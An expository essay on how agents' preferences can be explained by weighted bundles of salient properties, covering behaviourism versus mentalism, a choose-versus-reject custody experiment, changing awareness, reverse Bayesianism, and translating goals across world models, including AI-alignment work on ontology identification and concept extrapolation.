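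When the record is incomplete, the two explanations can differ in what they let the host predict. Suppose Coco's baskets without chocolate have held only big and small fruit, and a medium fruit now appears in such a basket. On the first explanation, the host can predict that Coco will be indifferent, because Coco perceives every fruit there as the empty bundle. On the second, the host can't yet make a prediction, because he hasn't seen how Coco ranks {medium} without chocolate.

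None of the criteria, then, selects sweetness over redness on the record alone. The host's best reason for betting on the greengage is that he knows people commonly eat fruit for its taste. That is a reasonable basis for a prediction, but it comes from his knowledge of other people, not from anything the guest has done.

### Is there a fact about the greengage?

The host assumes that one of his explanations may already be true, although the guest has never seen a greengage. Whether the host is entitled to assume this depends on what preferences are. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) contrasts two views. Behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing what people do. Mentalists hold that they are real, like electrons, even if we can't observe them directly. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a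 strong form of behaviourism in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". On their view, two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent.

If the guest's preferences merely summarize his past choices, the two explanations summarize the same choices in different ways, and neither is right or wrong about the greengage. If preferences are mental states, he may already care about sweetness and not colour, in which case one explanation is true before anyone tests it.

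Dietrich and List argue for mentalism by comparing economics with other sciences. If the best theory of a subject posits something, scientists provisionally accept that it exists unless they have a reason to doubt the theory. The best theories of economic choice posit states that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that those states exist. They add that an economist could accept only choices as evidence and still be a mentalist, just as archaeologists study pots and pans to learn how people lived.

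In Herfeld's interview *In Favor of Mentalism in Economics*, List adds that behaviourism makes preferences useless as explanations. A preference for apples over oranges can't explain why someone picks apples if it is only the tendency to pick them, just as gravity would explain nothing if it were only the fact that objects attract each other. Herfeld objects that the standard theories of choice are poorly confirmed, so it is unclear why anyone should believe in what they posit. List answers that better theories will still have to refer to mental states. This is a fair defence of preferences and beliefs in general, but it offers less support for weighing relations, which a better theory might not need.

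Guala thinks Dietrich and List's case for mentalism is too easy. If something plays the right part in motivating action, they treat that as a sign that it is a mental state, which suggests economists have been discussing mental states all along without realizing it. But economists who resist mentalism mainly worry about how much psychology their theories should include, and a definition doesn't settle that. Guala thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents, including committees. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, also argues that hypotheses like Dietrich and List's reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs.

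For the host's purposes, a disposition is enough. A glass can be fragile though nobody has dropped it, and the guest can be disposed to take a greengage though nobody has offered him one. So even without mentalism, there can be a fact about how he ranks the greengage, provided that preferences are more than a record of past choices. Mentalism makes a difference when two explanations agree about every possible choice, as the two explanations of Coco do. If there are only dispositions to choose, neither explanation is truer than the other, but Dietrich and List can say that the two describe different minds. They make a similar point about Sen's polite guest, who may be following a norm of politeness or seeking approval. Each explanation could lead us to expect a different answer if we asked him why he took the smaller slice and he replied sincerely.

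The behavioural view still has defenders. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, responds to the objection that we can't infer preferences from choices without appealing to beliefs. She argues that this commits behaviourists to mentalism only about which options the agent is choosing between, and that preference itself can remain behavioural. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, opposes this revival. But even Thoma allows the agent's mind to affect how we describe the options, and a list of properties is one such description. A behaviourist of her kind could therefore share the host's difficulty with sweetness and redness.

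### Awarding and denying custody

So far the guest has only had to choose which fruit to take. If he had a settled ranking of the fruits, it should not matter whether the host asked him which one he wanted or which he would give up. The psychologist Eldar Shafir tested a similar assumption in a 1993 experiment, which Shafir and Cheek (2024) describe and revisit in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*.

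Participants imagined serving on a jury that had to give one of two divorced parents sole custody of a child. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work-related travel and minor health problems. Some participants had to say which parent should receive custody, and others had to say which parent should be denied it.

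When people were asked which parent should be awarded custody, 64% chose Parent B. When they were asked which should be denied custody, 55% also chose Parent B. If the wording made no difference, the two figures should have added up to about 100%, not 119%. Parent B has more strengths and more weaknesses than the other parent, and Shafir's explanation is that people give more weight to strengths when they choose and to weaknesses when they reject.

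Two later projects, published in 2018 and 2021, reused the original problem and failed to reproduce the result. Shafir and Cheek respond that the descriptions no longer mean what they did. In 2022 they asked people to rate the attributes from −5 to 5, and all five of Parent A's supposedly neutral attributes received positive average ratings, between 1.24 and 2.62. They then wrote two new versions with updated attributes and gave them to larger samples:

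| Version | Participants | Awarded custody to B | Denied custody to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1993) | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| First new version | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Second new version | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119% |

Shafir and Cheek registered both new studies in advance, so the effect is hard to dismiss as chance. Their account of the failed replications is less certain, because the original attribute ratings are lost and nobody can check how much they have changed. The effect also seems to depend on choosing the attributes carefully, so it may not appear every time people reject something.

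If the effect is real, it creates a new version of the host's problem. The question may change the weights, as Shafir proposes, but a fixed weighing relation could produce the same answers if Parent B's strengths are salient to people awarding custody and B's weaknesses to people denying it. The relation would only have to rank B's strengths above the empty bundle and B's weaknesses below it. By Dietrich and List's result about constant salience, the answers alone don't distinguish this explanation from one in which the same properties are always salient, including "the question is whom to reject". In that second explanation, adding this property to both parents' bundles would reverse their ranking, so the relation wouldn't be separable.

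A record of which attributes people looked at or mentioned might favour one of these explanations. Until the shopkeeper has such evidence about Ines, he should be careful with a ranking he has inferred from what she puts in her basket, because it may not predict which yoghurt she puts back when she can't afford them all at the till.

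## What happens when new properties come into view

The shopkeeper's inferences about Ines all concern properties she already knew. One day she picks up the strawberry yoghurt, reads on the lid that it comes from sustainable production, and takes it instead of the cherry. He had expected her to be indifferent between the two, since both are low-fat and fruit-flavoured. He now has to work out what has changed in her and how much of her old ranking he can still rely on.

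### Learning, caring and becoming aware

Perhaps Ines already cared about sustainable production and had assumed that no yoghurt in this fridge was produced sustainably. In that case she has learned something about one pot. Her probabilities change, but her salient properties and her weighing relation stay the same.

Or perhaps she had known for years which yoghurts were sustainable, and something has now made her care about that property. Dietrich and List describe a wine drinker who has always known something about acidity and oak but is unmoved by these subtler characteristics until they become salient. Their political example is the realignment of American voters. They cite the political scientists Miller and Schofield, who observe that income and class strongly predicted how people voted in 1960, but that racial issues had largely displaced class by 2000.

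Making a new property salient can reverse a preference. Suppose a voter is 1 unit away from party X on economic policy and 4 units away on social values. Party Y is 2 units away on economic policy and 1 on social values. If only economic policy is salient, she prefers X. If social values become salient too, the distances add up to 5 for X and 3 for Y, so she prefers Y. Neither party has moved, and she has learned nothing new about either. A politician who is losing on one dimension can therefore gain by drawing attention to another, a form of manipulation that William Riker called heresthetics.

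Ines had never thought about how yoghurt is produced, so she has become aware of this property for the first time. In *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, Dietrich (2018) distinguishes two kinds of unawareness. Unawareness is radical if a person cannot, even in principle, imagine the thing, such as a flavour she has never experienced. It is non-radical if she could consider the thing but does not, as when a cook forgets to ask how salty a dish will taste. Ines knew about farms and pollution, so her unawareness was probably non-radical.

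A person can become aware of a property without caring about it. Dietrich and List point out that deliberation can help people draw a distinction they hadn't drawn before, but people may still not think the distinction matters.

### Representing a property that the agent has never considered

Dietrich and List built their model mainly for cases like the voter's, in which a known property becomes salient. But they mention awareness as one possible account of salience, so the model can represent Ines too. The modeller includes "sustainable" in the list of possible properties from the start, but Ines's motivational states all leave it out until she reads the lid.

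This treatment obscures a difference between Ines and a neighbour who has always known about sustainable farming and doesn't care about it. Before Ines reads the lid, both women can be in the same motivational state and rank the yoghurts the same way. Reading the lid may then change Ines's ranking but not the neighbour's. The modeller has to explain this with a separate hypothesis about which situations make the property salient for each woman.

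If the weighing relation never changes, it must already rank {sustainable} against {low-fat} before Ines has considered sustainability. This is hard to believe on the cognitivist reading, because she can't have judged the worth of something she has never thought about. On the dispositional reading, she may already be disposed to prefer one bundle to the other. But her preference may depend on how she first comes across the property. A picture of a clean river might make her value it highly, while a report about misleading labels might put her off. If so, she has no single disposition for the relation to represent, and it is more accurate to say that her weighing relation grows when she reads the lid, though her ranking of the old bundles can stay the same.

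### Which old preferences stand

We can read the unsatisfied-additions axiom as a rule for preserving preferences. When a new property becomes salient, the agent's preferences between options that lack it stay the same, but any comparison involving an option that has it may require a new judgement.

Suppose the strawberry yoghurt is the only sustainable one. Ines must still prefer the cherry to the plain and the plain to the vanilla. But the strawberry's salient bundle is now {low-fat, fruit-flavoured, sustainable}, so the equal-properties axiom no longer requires her to rank it level with the cherry. She can again put it in any of the seven possible places in her ranking.

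If the cherry yoghurt is sustainable as well, the only preference Ines must keep is for the plain over the vanilla. The cherry and the strawberry tie because they have the same salient bundle, but the pair can rank in any of five places relative to the other two. The shopkeeper can no longer be sure that Ines prefers the cherry to the plain, although the cherry yoghurt hasn't changed.

If her weighing relation is separable, a single new judgement may restore that preference. We know that she ranks {fruit-flavoured} above ∅. If she also ranks {sustainable} above ∅, then {fruit-flavoured, sustainable} must rank above ∅, and adding "low-fat" to both sides puts the cherry yoghurt above the plain one. If she ranks {sustainable} below ∅, perhaps because she expects such yoghurt to taste worse, the shopkeeper still has to find out whether the fruit flavour outweighs the sustainability for her.

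The rule also assumes that Ines knows which yoghurts lack the new property. The vanilla might be sustainable even though its lid doesn't mention production. Dietrich and List's version of the axiom for uncertain prospects guarantees an old preference only if the new property has zero probability under both prospects. If Ines thinks there is a 1% chance that the vanilla is sustainable, the axiom doesn't apply to her preference for the plain.

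Expected utility still makes a reversal unlikely. Let the weighing function W give the empty bundle a value of 0 and {low-fat} a value of 1, and suppose Ines is certain that the plain isn't sustainable. The plain is then worth 1 to her and the vanilla 0.01 × W({sustainable}). She will prefer the vanilla only if she values sustainability alone more than a hundred times as much as low fat.

### Testing the Bordeaux reply

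The diner who switched from McDonald's to the vegan restaurant when Bordeaux became salient seemed to break this rule, since neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List replied that "the food is sophisticated" had become salient along with the wine. We can test this reply because, combined with the axiom, it has consequences for other situations.

If only the wine became salient, the man would still have to prefer McDonald's. For example, he might develop an allergy to red wine and start checking whether restaurants serve it, without becoming more interested in fine food.

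If only sophistication became salient, perhaps because he is taking a food critic to dinner, he would have to prefer the vegan restaurant. He prefers it when both properties are salient, and because neither restaurant serves Bordeaux, by the axiom whether the wine is salient can't affect this preference.

He must also rank McDonald's against a kebab shop as he always did, provided that the kebab shop has neither wine nor sophisticated food.

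If an observer got the man to think about sophisticated food without mentioning wine, and he still preferred McDonald's, that would be evidence against the reply. So the reply alone doesn't make the axiom unfalsifiable. The axiom becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders rely on the formal reading and respond to every failed test by adding another property.

Even a correct reply of this kind may come too late to help the shopkeeper predict what Ines will do, because he has to know in advance which other properties will become salient along with the new one. If reading about sustainable production also makes her think about packaging and animal welfare, her old preferences are guaranteed to hold only between yoghurts that have none of the newly salient properties.

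### When the absence of a property matters too

Ines might also start to count it against a yoghurt that it isn't sustainable. If "sustainable" and "not sustainable" both become salient, every yoghurt has one of these properties. The unsatisfied-additions axiom then never applies, and none of her old preferences is guaranteed. For example, the plain and the vanilla used to have the bundles {low-fat} and ∅. If neither is sustainable, their bundles become {low-fat, not sustainable} and {not sustainable}, and the axiom allows her to reverse her ranking of the two.

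Even if only one of the two properties becomes salient, it matters which one. Suppose a larger shop sells twenty yoghurts, ten of them sustainable. They form 190 pairs, and the number of old preferences that each axiom guarantees depends on what becomes salient:

| Newly salient | Unsatisfied-additions axiom | Shared-additions axiom |
|---|---|---|
| "sustainable" | 45 pairs, with neither yoghurt sustainable | 90 pairs |
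| "not sustainable" | 45 pairs, with both yoghurts sustainable | 90 pairs |
| both properties | none | 90 pairs |

The shared-additions axiom guarantees the same 90 preferences in each case, because it applies whenever both yoghurts are sustainable or neither is. An observer who relies on it doesn't need to know whether Ines is attracted by sustainability or put off by its absence. But the axiom rules out a shared property affecting the two options differently, as red wine may improve steak more than fish. The other 100 pairs each contain one sustainable yoghurt and one that isn't, so they may need new judgements whichever axiom the observer uses.

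The model that Dietrich and List published in 2011 avoids choosing between a property and its negation by using dimensions. Every yoghurt has some position on a dimension such as carbon emissions, so none can lack it. In the simple version of their axiom, making a dimension salient can change a preference between two options only if they have different positions on it. If at least three dimensions can affect the agent's preferences and each is continuous, their axioms imply that the utility of an option x is

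u(x) = the sum of v_j(x_j) over all salient dimensions j,

where x_j is the option's position on dimension j and v_j(x_j) is the value of that position to the agent. A newly salient dimension adds a term to the sum and leaves the old terms unchanged. The theory doesn't determine how large the new term is.

A modeller who uses properties could instead exclude negations from the list. Dietrich and List permit this, since they leave open which propositions can serve as reasons and allow restrictions on their logical form. But the exclusion is hard to justify on the simplest account of salience, where drawing a distinction is enough to make a property salient. Anyone who can pick out the sustainable yoghurts can also pick out the rest, so both the property and its negation would be salient.

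Dietrich and List's footnotes describe a strict form of this account, in which an agent's reasons are exactly the propositions she can express with the distinctions she draws. These include combinations such as "low-fat or sustainable". Neither yoghurt is sustainable, but only the plain is low-fat, so the two differ on this newly salient property, and even the shared-additions axiom doesn't guarantee that Ines still prefers the plain to the vanilla. Such a combination exists for any two options she could already tell apart, so neither axiom guarantees any of her old strict preferences.

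The conservation rule therefore depends on salience being selective. This is plausible if salience is a matter of attention, because a person can look for the word "sustainable" on lids without thinking about its absence from other lids. The rule is of little use if a property becomes salient as soon as the agent learns to distinguish the options that have it.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Other theories deal directly with an agent who becomes aware of new possibilities. They respond to Lancaster's complaint that, in traditional consumer theory, even a complete record of a consumer's preferences among the old goods provides no information about her new preferences when a new good appears.

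Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010) starts with the acts an agent thinks she can perform and the consequences she knows about. A state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 conceivable states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9, including the original four. If she discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two according to which consequence the new act would have.

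She may also discover a link between a familiar act and a familiar consequence. French doctors in Panama put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. They didn't realize that the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. They knew about both the bowls and the fever, but hadn't considered that the bowls might contribute to the fever.

In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent rules out some states and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In reverse Bayesianism, new states become possible and the agent lowers the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. Suppose four old states have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the agent gives the new states a total of 20%. The old probabilities then fall to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. The theory requires the ratios between the old probabilities to stay the same, but it doesn't determine how much probability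 the new states get in total.

For new consequences, the rule follows from an axiom that resembles the shared-additions axiom. If two acts have the same results as each other in every new state, the agent's preference between them must stay the same. Another axiom preserves her ranking of lotteries over old consequences. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, these determine what happens to her old probabilities and utilities, but they allow any utility for a new consequence. One of Karni and Vierø's examples is syphilis, which Europeans first encountered after the discovery of the New World. A European who obeyed the theory would rank gambles on familiar outcomes as before, but we couldn't infer from those rankings how bad he would find syphilis.

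In later models, an agent can expect discoveries and assign a utility to consequences she can't yet describe. This may help explain why someone is wary of the unknown, but it doesn't determine how much she will value a particular discovery once she makes it.

Richard Bradley has defended reverse Bayesianism, the rule for probabilities, while Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticized it. One difficulty is that becoming aware of a new possibility can change how well an agent's old beliefs explain her evidence. Suppose Ines buys a yoghurt labelled fat-free and finds it creamy. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the dairy is lying and a 10% chance that it is honest and her sense of taste has misled her. Then it occurs to her that starch can make a fat-free yoghurt creamy, and she gives this explanation a probability of 60%. If she obeys reverse Bayesianism, the old explanations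 keep their nine-to-one ratio and fall to 36% and 4%, but the probability that the dairy is honest rises from 10% to 64%.

This example refutes reverse Bayesianism if the rule is supposed to fix the odds of honesty against dishonesty. It doesn't refute the rule if the rule applies only to the detailed states that Ines had already considered, since the ratio of their probabilities hasn't changed. But a discovery can also rule out one of the old states, which changes that ratio too. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the theory to allow for such discoveries.

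### When old outcomes split

Karni and Vierø's theory suits the discovery of syphilis better than it suits the yoghurt lid. With the lid, Ines has found a difference between outcomes that she used to treat as the same, rather than adding a separate outcome to her old ones.

Dietrich allows for both kinds of discovery. In his example, a planner is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If the planner hasn't thought of tsunamis, his list of possible states is incomplete. If he has thought of them but not of the directions they might come from, his description of the states is too coarse. An agent's description of outcomes can also be incomplete or too coarse.

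Dietrich derives three rules for when the agent's awareness changes. Probabilities of unaffected events change in proportion, as in reverse Bayesianism. Probabilities that represent objective risk never change. Utilities of outcomes that the agent still describes in the same way may change their zero and unit, but the ratios between their differences stay the same. For example, utilities of 0, 1 and 3 could become 10, 12 and 16, but not 10, 12 and 13.

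These rules don't determine the utility of an outcome that the agent has split. Suppose Ines used to treat "a low-fat plain yoghurt" as a single outcome and now distinguishes sustainable ones from unsustainable ones. Both are new outcomes, so she has to evaluate both afresh. In the property-based theory, by contrast, if "sustainable" is the only newly salient property, the unsustainable yoghurt keeps its old bundle and its old place relative to others that lack the property. Dietrich's theory is therefore closer to the case in which a property and its absence both become salient. It describes Ines better if she now thinks less of a yoghurt for being unsustainable, while the property-based rule describes her better if she only gives credit for sustainability.

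All these theories assume that enough of the agent's old descriptions still make sense after the discovery, which may not be true if she adopts a different world model. They also don't determine how much she values a newly discovered property. If Ines values sustainability for its own sake, the shopkeeper can't work out how much she values it from her old preferences, because none of them concerned sustainability.

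But she may value it because of something she already cared about. If she has always wanted clean rivers and now believes that sustainable farms pollute less, that desire and her new belief together determine how much the lid matters to her. The property is then a means to something else, like Schwarz's umbrella, which one carries to stay dry. The shopkeeper could learn more by asking why the lid impressed her than by studying another month of her receipts.

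## Carrying properties over to a different world model

When Ines reads the lid, she adds one distinction to her model of the world and keeps the rest. Her nutrition course leads her to replace part of the model. Let X be the set of states in her old model and Y the set of states in her new one. She has ranked the members of X but none of the members of Y, and she now believes that the actual state belongs to Y.

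She could match each new state with an old one and give it the old state's place in the ranking. Or she could identify which of her old properties each new state has and apply her weighing relation to those bundles of properties.

### Matching states

De Blanc works out how to match states for agents whose models have finitely many hidden states, meaning states the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the model enters a hidden state, and the agent receives an observation. The probability of each next state depends on the current state and the action, and the probability of each observation depends only on the state the model is in. A matrix of transition probabilities Tᵃ for each action a, and a matrix of observation probabilities A, therefore describe the whole model. The old and new models have the same possible actions and observations.

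The translation is a function φ from new states to old ones. If U gives the utilities of old states, then U(φ(y)) is the utility of a new state y. De Blanc allows φ to return probabilities, so a new state can correspond to each of two old states with a probability of 50%. Its utility is then the average of their utilities.

He wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close. To achieve this, he adds a function in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse, and measures how well each model can simulate the other. For example, the agent can predict an action's result in the new model by translating its current state into the old model, working out the result there, and translating it back.

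De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to minimize the total error of such predictions:

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all states, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The first two terms measure how badly the old model predicts the new model's transitions and observations, and the last two measure how badly the new model predicts the old one's.

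In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc searched for the best translation by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none helps. The search can stop at different answers, so he ran it ten times and kept the best:

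| Location in the new corridor | Corresponding location in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about 50% probability each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the new corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

The translation is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent moves left from location 4 to location 3. To predict this with the old model, the agent translates location 4 as the old location 3, moves left to the old location 2, and translates back. The result is location 2 with a probability of about 72% and location 3, the right answer, with only 27%. De Blanc's remark that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original is true at the ends of the corridor, but an agent that starts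 in the middle of the new corridor returns there with a probability of only 28%.

These errors don't affect an agent that wants to reach the right end, but they could affect an agent with another goal. Suppose the agent wanted to stand at the third of the four locations, which is third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor, location 3 is third from the left and location 4 is second from the right. De Blanc's map gives location 4 a utility of 1 and location 3 a utility of about 0.5. If the agent cared about its distance from the left end, it will now go to the wrong place.

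The procedure uses only structure, so it also can't distinguish old states that behave identically. Suppose an agent wants a sealed box to contain a diamond rather than a piece of glass, but nothing it can do or observe would reveal which is inside. Swapping the two old states leaves the total error unchanged, so the procedure might match the new diamond state with the old glass state.

De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He leaves open how to extend it to continuous models, to models with time steps of different lengths, and to agents that acquire new sensors or motors.

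### State maps and property tests

Suppose that every new state y corresponds to exactly one old state, f(y). If Ines translates utilities, she ranks new states as she ranked the corresponding old ones. If she translates properties through the same map, a new state has a property exactly when its old counterpart does, so M(y) = M(f(y)). Her weighing relation then gives, for any new states y and z:

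y ≽ z if and only if M(f(y)) ≥ M(f(z)), which holds if and only if f(y) ≽ f(z).

The two methods produce the same ranking whichever properties are salient, so properties add nothing in this case. If Ines can add up the fatty acids in every yoghurt and find an old yoghurt with the same total fat and flavour as a new one, she can give the new one the same place in her ranking without asking why she put the old one there.

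Properties help when the states of the old and new models don't match. Suppose that in Ines's old model all low-fat yoghurts were sour and all full-fat ones were mild. She then learns that sourness depends on the bacterial culture, and her new model includes a mild low-fat yoghurt. No old state corresponds to it. It has the fat content of one old yoghurt and the taste of another, so a state map has to match it to one of them or assign a probability to each. If only fat is salient to Ines, she can rank the new yoghurt without a state map. She tests it for fat, finds the bundle {low-fat}, and ranks it level with the sour low-fat yoghurt.

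If three properties are salient, Ines needs three yes-or-no tests, which sort the new states into at most eight bundles. A state map from 2,000 new states to 1,000 old ones is a matrix with two million entries. De Blanc's criterion also counts errors about every transition and observation, including those that make no difference to what the agent values. Comparing these numbers somewhat understates the difficulty of the property tests, because each test must give the right answer for all 2,000 new states. But a test for fat can succeed even if Ines's old beliefs about fermentation were entirely wrong.

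Ines can also use successful tests to build a state map. If every bundle in Y belonged to some old state, she can match each new state with any old state that has the same bundle. This map gives the right ranking, although it may misrepresent everything she doesn't care about. Property tests therefore do more than every possible state map only if a new state has a bundle that no old state had. This happens if both fat and sourness are salient to Ines. Her old yoghurts then had the bundles {low-fat, sour} and ∅, while the mild low-fat yoghurt has the bundle {low-fat}. If she has never ranked that bundle, she needs a new judgement or an assumption such as separability. In the meantime, she can keep her ranking of new states with familiar bundles.

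The tests can also preserve a distinction that a utility function loses. "Third from the left" and "second from the right" apply to the same location in the old corridor, so a utility function on the four locations can't record which property the agent cares about. Dietrich and List's results still hold if two properties that belong to exactly the same options count as different, and the agent's motivational state may then contain only one of these two. If it does, the agent has a reason to prefer location 3 or location 4 in the new corridor, depending on which property it is, and a direct test for that property finds the right location. An observer who has seen the agent only in the old corridor can't tell which test to apply, just as the host couldn't tell whether his guest liked sweet fruit or red fruit.

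### When the translation is uncertain

A new state that corresponds to two old states with 50% probability each resembles an uncertain prospect. For a prospect P and a motivational state M, Dietrich and List define a distribution P_M over bundles, which gives each bundle the total probability of the options that have it as their salient bundle. Under their axioms, the agent's preference between two prospects P and Q depends only on P_M and Q_M, so uncertainty between the two old states can matter only if their salient bundles differ.

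The agent can therefore leave the translation uncertain if all the candidates have the same salient bundle. For example, the middle of the new corridor might correspond to either of two old locations, neither of which is at the right end. If the agent cares only about being at the right end, both locations have the empty bundle, so it makes no difference which is the better match.

If the candidates have different bundles, the agent can use the weighing function W to calculate an expected value. This generally requires the probabilities of whole bundles, not just of each property. The shopper described earlier valued burgers with buns at 3, burgers alone at 2, nothing at 0 and buns alone at −1. Suppose a new way of classifying food leaves her 50% sure that a product contains what she used to call a burger and 50% sure that it contains what she used to call a bun. The product's expected value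 is 1.5 if it must contain both or neither, but 0.5 if it must contain exactly one. The separate probabilities would be enough if her weights were additive.

One objection to this use of probability is that prospects in Dietrich and List's theory usually represent uncertainty about what will happen. An agent in the middle of the new corridor may know exactly where it is, and no further observation will show that it was really at the second of four locations. The 50% measures how well the old description fits, so the agent needs a reason to treat it as a chance of getting what it wants.

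*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, recommends instead that an artificial agent ask its programmers what they meant if its goal has several possible interpretations in the new model, especially if those interpretations favour different plans. To ask them, the agent has to find its programmers in the new model. If its old model described them as made of carbon atoms and its new one contains only quantum fields, identifying them raises the same problem as interpreting the goal.

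### Carbon atoms and protons

The main example in *ontology identification* is an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, each atom is a basic object with a type number (carbon is 6) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers define diamond as type-6 atoms that are each bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent then encounters evidence of nuclear physics.

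If the agent can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, it will conclude that a giant computer built from such atoms simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows, because that is the simplest such world that fits the evidence. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation and have no interest in the diamonds its programmers wanted.

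A more sensible agent would adopt the nuclear model and decide that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons. De Blanc's criterion doesn't quite permit this repair. Carbon-14 has six protons but eight neutrons instead of the usual six, and it slowly decays into nitrogen. In the old model, carbon never turns into nitrogen. Suppose the agent matches atoms in the two models strictly by their number of protons. Predictions made through the old model then give the decay a probability of zero, while the new model gives it a positive probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is therefore infinite, and so is the total error. The agent can make the error finite only if its translation occasionally confuses carbon with nitrogen. A test that counts protons doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't have to reproduce carbon's behaviour.

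Somebody still has to choose the test for carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The proton test counts it as carbon, but a test that also required six neutrons would exclude it. The programmers did not have to choose between these tests when the old model treated carbon as indivisible. *Ontology identification* compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People may agree on all the facts about which parts of a human mind chimpanzees have and still have to decide how much a mind with only some of those parts should matter to them. Redefining a valued property in terms of its parts can therefore settle a question of value that nobody had considered.

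### Finding what plays the same role

One way to get a test is to describe what carbon does and look for whatever does the same in the new model. The philosopher David Lewis defended a general account of this kind, on which a theoretical term refers to whatever plays the role its theory gives it. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changes, so its programmers would not need to know in advance how a future model will represent carbon.

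The role is hard to describe precisely enough. *Ontology identification* suggests looking for things that bond to four similar things. Silicon atoms also do this, and crystalline silicon has the same arrangement of atoms as diamond, so an agent using this test might fill the universe with silicon.

The article also gives a fuller description, which in familiar terms describes atoms with six electrons, six protons and six neutrons that share electrons with four similar atoms in a tetrahedral arrangement. This excludes silicon, but it is too strict. About 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If an atom counts only when it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons, about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond are excluded. The description also relies on nuclear physics, which the programmers in the example don't know.

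Another option is to define diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This definition doesn't mention atoms, so it still applies when the theory of atoms changes. But cut glass or a screen in front of the camera can cause very similar pictures. Defining something by its role identifies it only if nothing else plays that role, and other agents may be able to change what causes the pictures.

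The search also requires a model in which the agent can identify objects and causes. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds in such a program. *Ontology identification* suggests restricting the agent to models with explicit causal structure, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent how variables influence one another over time. In such a model the agent can at least trace a picture to its cause.

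The article also suggests a model with several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when studying how an aircraft flies and about atoms when studying the metal, and can use both descriptions at once. An agent with such a model might keep "carbon" at the chemical level after adding protons at a lower one, so most of its old goal would need no translation. But the article doesn't offer a formal theory of how to reason with these models. Carbon-14 would also still be a borderline case.

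### Learning a test from examples

People can often recognize a thing without being able to describe its role. An agent might similarly learn to recognize carbon from labelled samples, then apply what it has learned in the new model. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has studied the difficulties of this approach under the names *model splintering* and *concept extrapolation*. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, a guide to this work, describes model splintering as what happens when features stop making sense because the model of the world has changed. Concept extrapolation is the skill of safely extending a concept from the narrow situation in which the agent learned it to a more general one.

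The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) uses the example of extending "mass" to special relativity, where the old concept has two natural successors. Rest mass is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass grows with speed and is double the rest mass at about 87% of the speed of light. For a moving car, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so an agent that learned "mass" from cars and cricket balls has no evidence about which successor to use for a fast particle.

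Similarly, suppose a learner has correctly sorted many samples of carbon and nitrogen. It might have learned to recognize how carbon bonds or how much a carbon atom weighs. Both tests work on ordinary samples, but they disagree about carbon-14, which bonds like carbon and weighs almost exactly as much as ordinary nitrogen. More ordinary samples won't distinguish the two tests, because only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14.

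Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, point out that when two features always occur together in the training data, the data don't determine the correct generalization. They propose learning a set of concepts instead of one. This is a sensible response to splintering, because an agent with several candidate tests can notice when they disagree. It could then ask someone whether carbon-14 counts, instead of silently following one test. But the agent can't tell from the disagreement which candidate is right.

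An earlier trial of the ACE algorithm used a computer game in which the training levels always had a coin at the right-hand end. A player trained on those levels can't tell whether the aim is to get the coin or to reach the end. *CoinRun* (2023) calls the algorithm's success in one test environment "a good start" and expresses the hope that it will work on many similar problems. Success in one game is weak evidence that the algorithm would also cope with a change as large as the one from atoms to nuclei.

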